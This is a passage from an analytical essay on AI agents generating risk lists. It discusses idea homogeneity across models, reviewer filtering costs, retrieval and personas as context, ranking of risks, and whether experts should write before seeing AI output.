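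Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures overstate the repetition. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they score high on similarity even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Among the original answers, pairs that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than first appeared. Nobody knows how it compares with human repetition on these requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

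Counting ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. When 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% included a river. Across twelve topics, prompts that asked for originality made the most common idea less dominant. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Adding "avoid obvious risks" to a prompt may similarly produce new wording more than new risks.

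Longer lists cover a wider range of ideas, but the gains are slow. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, had GPT-4o propose products for college students and measured how close its ideas came to 200 ideas from students. Going from 100 to 1,000 machine ideas cut the average distance from a student idea to the nearest machine idea by 12%. For the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell by only 7%. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a similar finding from Moon and colleagues, that each extra AI essay added fewer new ideas than each extra human essay and that the gap widened as the collection grew.

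### What filtering costs

When an agent produces fewer new ideas, reviewers spend more time for each useful one they find. In an invented example, an agent lists 200 risks, two reviewers each spend three minutes on every item, and 20 of the risks turn out to be useful. The agent then lists another 200, of which only six are both useful and new.

| Batch | Items to read | Reviewers' time | Useful risks | Time per useful risk |
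|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 risks | 200 | 20 hours | 20 | 1 hour |
| Next 200 risks | 200 | 20 hours | 6 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| First 200, after a model removes 80 | 120 | 12 hours | 18 | 40 minutes |

The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the model removes 80 items as duplicates, including two useful risks it should have kept. This saves eight hours of reviewing, which is worthwhile unless one of the two was the most important risk on the list. Reviewing time matters as much as yield. If each item took ten minutes, about what a commenter estimated for the proposals in TASTE, the first batch would take 67 hours.

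Tired or hurried reviewers may also accept too much. In an AI impact workshop described in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), one participant said that people under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said".

### Merging, stopping and mixing models

The usual first remedy is to merge duplicates. In Fröhling and colleagues' pipeline, merging removed less than a fifth of the risks generated for the toy and the griefbot, and it barely increased the variety of the rest. In one run, the average similarity between risks fell only from 0.342 to 0.336. A looser rule would remove more near-repeats, but it would also merge risks that only sound alike. Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity scores only modestly predicted whether two answers expressed the same idea.

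Preventing duplicates may work better than removing them. Fröhling and colleagues found that one agent seldom repeated itself, while agents that could not see one another's answers often overlapped. In the product study, GPT-4o's ideas were also much less varied when each came from a separate session than when it wrote a whole list. An agent could therefore receive the list so far and add only what is missing. Govers and colleagues built a tool that did this with the notes already on a team's board, but they did not measure how many duplicates it prevented.

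Terwiesch and colleagues compared several other remedies using sets of 100 product ideas. They scored each set as one minus the average similarity between its ideas, so a higher score means a more varied set.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
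| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step instructions | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 0.679 |
| A model told twice to make existing ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

Pooling almost matched the students, but GPT-4 Turbo, one of the four pooled models, scored 0.756 by itself. The difference is within the margin of error. Pooling mainly saves the user from having to find out which model gives the most varied output. It is also unlikely to remove shared blind spots. In *IDEAFix* (2026), models from different providers kept proposing similar solutions, mostly digital ones, even with prompts meant to make them more creative. The five models in the lung-medicine study likewise ranked the same two kinds of risk highest.

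Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the revised products gained the same new feature, a scent. A risk agent told to be more imaginative might similarly turn every item into a societal collapse, and some of Fröhling and colleagues' lists already tend toward such scenarios.

A team could limit the reading by stopping once a new run adds fewer than, say, two new risks, since new risks became rare as runs accumulated in the CHI study. This rule is a proposal, and a different model or prompt might still find more risks. A rule based on useful risks would fit the costs in the worked example better, but people would need to review a sample of each batch.

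### Supplying the missing context

The agents in the CHI study had only a short description of each product and a one-word attitude, which helps explain why they missed the case of a child who confides abuse only to a toy. A model can also omit harms it has enough information to describe, as GPT-4 did in the stories that Barnett and colleagues studied. Better questions may be enough to elicit those harms, but documents or people have to supply information the model never learned.

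Retrieving documents can narrow a list as well as broaden it. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of choosing eight papers for a model to read before it proposed machine-learning research. The model's ideas based on the same eight papers were 6% to 18% less varied than those it wrote without any. When the researchers combined ideas from different sets of papers, four of the five methods produced 10% to 18% more variety than using no papers.

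The narrowing probably occurs because a model relies on very little of what it receives. Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time from the model's input and measured how much its predictions for the same text changed. In 79% of ideas, one of the same two papers, out of eight, had the most influence on each part of the proposal. The first paper shown received 22% to 35% of the measured influence, even after the papers were shuffled. An equal share would be 12.5%.

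An agent scanning for griefbot risks should therefore read different documents in different runs, and in a different order each time. One run might use court rulings, another guidance for bereavement counsellors and a third complaints to funeral directors. This design is untested for risk lists, and its benefit may be shrinking. With 2025 models, retrieval slightly increased variety on average, but with the 2026 versions it slightly reduced variety. Retrieval's effect on quality improved over the same period, mainly because ideas written without papers got worse. The quality scores came from a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and correlated at only 0.31 with the ratings of three doctoral students.

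Retrieval also depends on someone having written down the relevant facts. *RiskRAG* draws on the documentation that developers publish with their models and on reports of real incidents. Only 14% of the 450,000 documents examined in the study mentioned any risk, and 96% of those had copied their risk section from another document. In a test with 50 developers, 74% preferred a RiskRAG report to a standard document. This result is encouraging for the format, but the test did not compare RiskRAG with the same language model without retrieval, so it can't show what the retrieved material added.

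Govers and colleagues gave teams a tool that combined GPT-4.1 with reports of past incidents. In ten workshops in mid-2025, 54 people assessed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys, with or without the tool. For the chatbot, teams with the tool listed 96 risks, compared with 80 without it, and professional raters found the risks more plausible and more severe. For kidney allocation, the number rose only from 42 to 46, and the ratings hardly changed, except that raters found the risks more specific to the system.

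Govers and colleagues conclude that current AI may help less where deep expertise matters. That may be true, but each condition had only two or three teams. They recruited participants from universities and companies in general, not from transplant medicine, and the raters were lawyers and AI engineers. Transplant surgeons might have got more from the tool or noticed errors that the raters missed.

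In these workshops, the risks people identified were more systemic and longer-term than the tool's, which mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. The CHI study found the reverse, but its prompts required systemic consequences, whereas the workshop tool used a general list of risk categories and limited each idea to 10 to 15 words. These different instructions may explain the different results.

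Giving an agent a professional persona takes less effort than other ways of adding context, but it supplies a point of view and no new facts. In the product study, random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, made ideas more varied. More eccentric ones, including Martians, gave no consistent improvement, and their ideas still clustered. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), detailed expert personas improved answers in five of eight kinds of task, including writing and science, but made models less accurate in all four subject areas on multiple-choice knowledge tests. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that irrelevant details in a persona can change a model's performance, and warns that calling a persona an expert may lead users to trust it too much. An agent told to be a palliative-care nurse might raise subjects that a plain prompt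 would miss, but a nurse would still need to check its claims about hospital practice.

People's own cases are the more promising source of context. Fröhling and colleagues propose starting with a small, concrete experience, such as how one family relies on a griefbot, and working up to effects on society. They also suggest prompting agents to consider people who are vulnerable in several ways at once, such as by gender, class and ethnicity. Another suggestion is to compare new technologies with old ones. For example, people first worried about altered images from Photoshop, but the larger problem, which came later, was a loss of trust in journalism.

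They did not test these proposals. The nearest result is from the product study, where GPT-4o's ideas became more varied when it worked on problems that students had identified. But random personas did at least as well, so the students' knowledge may not have caused the gain. To test the proposals directly, researchers could ask teachers to describe incidents with toys, give those accounts to one agent but not another, and count how many risks on a separate expert list each agent found.

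### Giving priorities some support

A model that has no evidence about how common or harmful a risk is may rank it by how often people write about it. *Doom Researching* describes models as producing ideas in proportion to their prevalence in existing text. This could explain why the lung-medicine models ranked misdiagnosis above deskilling, which is a newer subject, but the lung-medicine study could not test that explanation. In the comparison with news coverage, GPT-4's mix of harms differed from the news, so if the mix reflected how often harms appear in text, that text was not only news. A better test would use harms with known rates and check whether a model's ranks follow those rates or the number of articles about each harm.

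The models' scores in *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* are hard to compare because the score levels had no definitions. No model gave any of its risks an impact below 3 out of 5. ChatGPT's average was 4.4 and Claude's was 3.5, a gap that could reflect different risks or just different ways of scoring. A simple remedy would be to give models definitions like those the AI-risk Delphi panel used, such as a number of deaths for each level of harm. This would make the scores comparable, though not necessarily correct.

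Another remedy is to require a source for each score, such as the colonoscopy study for deskilling. Citations in AI-written reports often fail to support the claims, so the agent would need to quote the passage it relied on, and a person would need to read it. The agent should leave the score blank where it found no evidence. This is still a proposal for risk lists, and it could favour well-studied risks over the new ones that a scan is supposed to find.

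Comparing risks in pairs would prevent a model from calling everything severe, because it has to choose between them. But the mostly near-chance results in TASTE suggest that this would not give the model better grounds for choosing. Asking for each comparison in both orders would at least expose unstable choices, which could be treated as ties. The 27 toy risks form 351 pairs, or 702 comparisons in both orders. A model can make these comparisons quickly, but an expert who spent one minute on each pair would need almost six hours.

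Experts can rank a shortlist much more easily, but asking them is not a complete remedy either. The leaders in the CHI study called a large share of the risks critical when they could choose as many as they liked. A hybrid scan could cap the final list, as the conservation scans do, and ask experts to record their reasons for each choice.

### Whether experts should write first

Fröhling and colleagues combine these remedies by dividing the work between agents and experts. They would automate early exploration, including horizon scanning, where the aim is to widen the search. People would stay involved wherever discussion helps them understand a problem and take responsibility for decisions. In strategic planning, for example, agents would suggest risks, and people would judge how plausible they are and add cultural context.

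One objection is that experts who start from an agent's list may stop looking beyond it, which designers call fixation. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, in which people who used AI images while designing became more fixated and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. It also cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI suggestions made people's stories individually more creative but more like one another.

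The narrowing may depend on everyone seeing the same suggestions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) points out that Doshi and Hauser generated all their suggestions with identical prompts. It repeated the experiment with suggestions from varied personas, and the results supported the idea that the variety of the suggestions determines the variety of the stories. A scan could similarly give each expert a different part of the agents' list. The experts would then have to exchange parts before ranking, since they can't compare risks they haven't seen.

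Anchoring could also have affected the leaders in the CHI study, who read the agents' list before adding their own risks. Without such a list, though, busy experts might not contribute at all.

Participants in the workshops run by Govers and colleagues generally preferred to start without the AI tool. One said that nobody wanted it until "we'd come up with our own ideas first". They found automatic suggestions intrusive and mostly turned to the tool when they got stuck or were short of time. They liked its help with grouping notes and its examples of real incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. The workshops did not test whether writing first produces a better list, because every team with the tool could use it throughout.

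*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reverses the proposed roles. In its experiments with metaphors, collective variety was highest when people produced the ideas, in their native language where possible, and AI polished the wording. Changing a model's settings made its metaphors more varied but less coherent. Agents may have more to offer in a risk scan than this result suggests, because a scan involves searching thousands of documents, while writing a metaphor doesn't require looking up facts.

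A compromise is to have each expert spend half an hour writing risks and cases before seeing any AI output. Agents would then search for related evidence, extend the cases and add risks the experts missed. The experts would review the combined list, without knowing who wrote what, and choose a fixed number of priorities. Nobody appears to have tested this full sequence on AI risks. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning experts to write first or to read the agents' list first, then comparing how many distinct, useful risks each group adds per hour. With 20 experts, writing first would take ten hours in total, half the time needed to review the 200 risks in the worked example.
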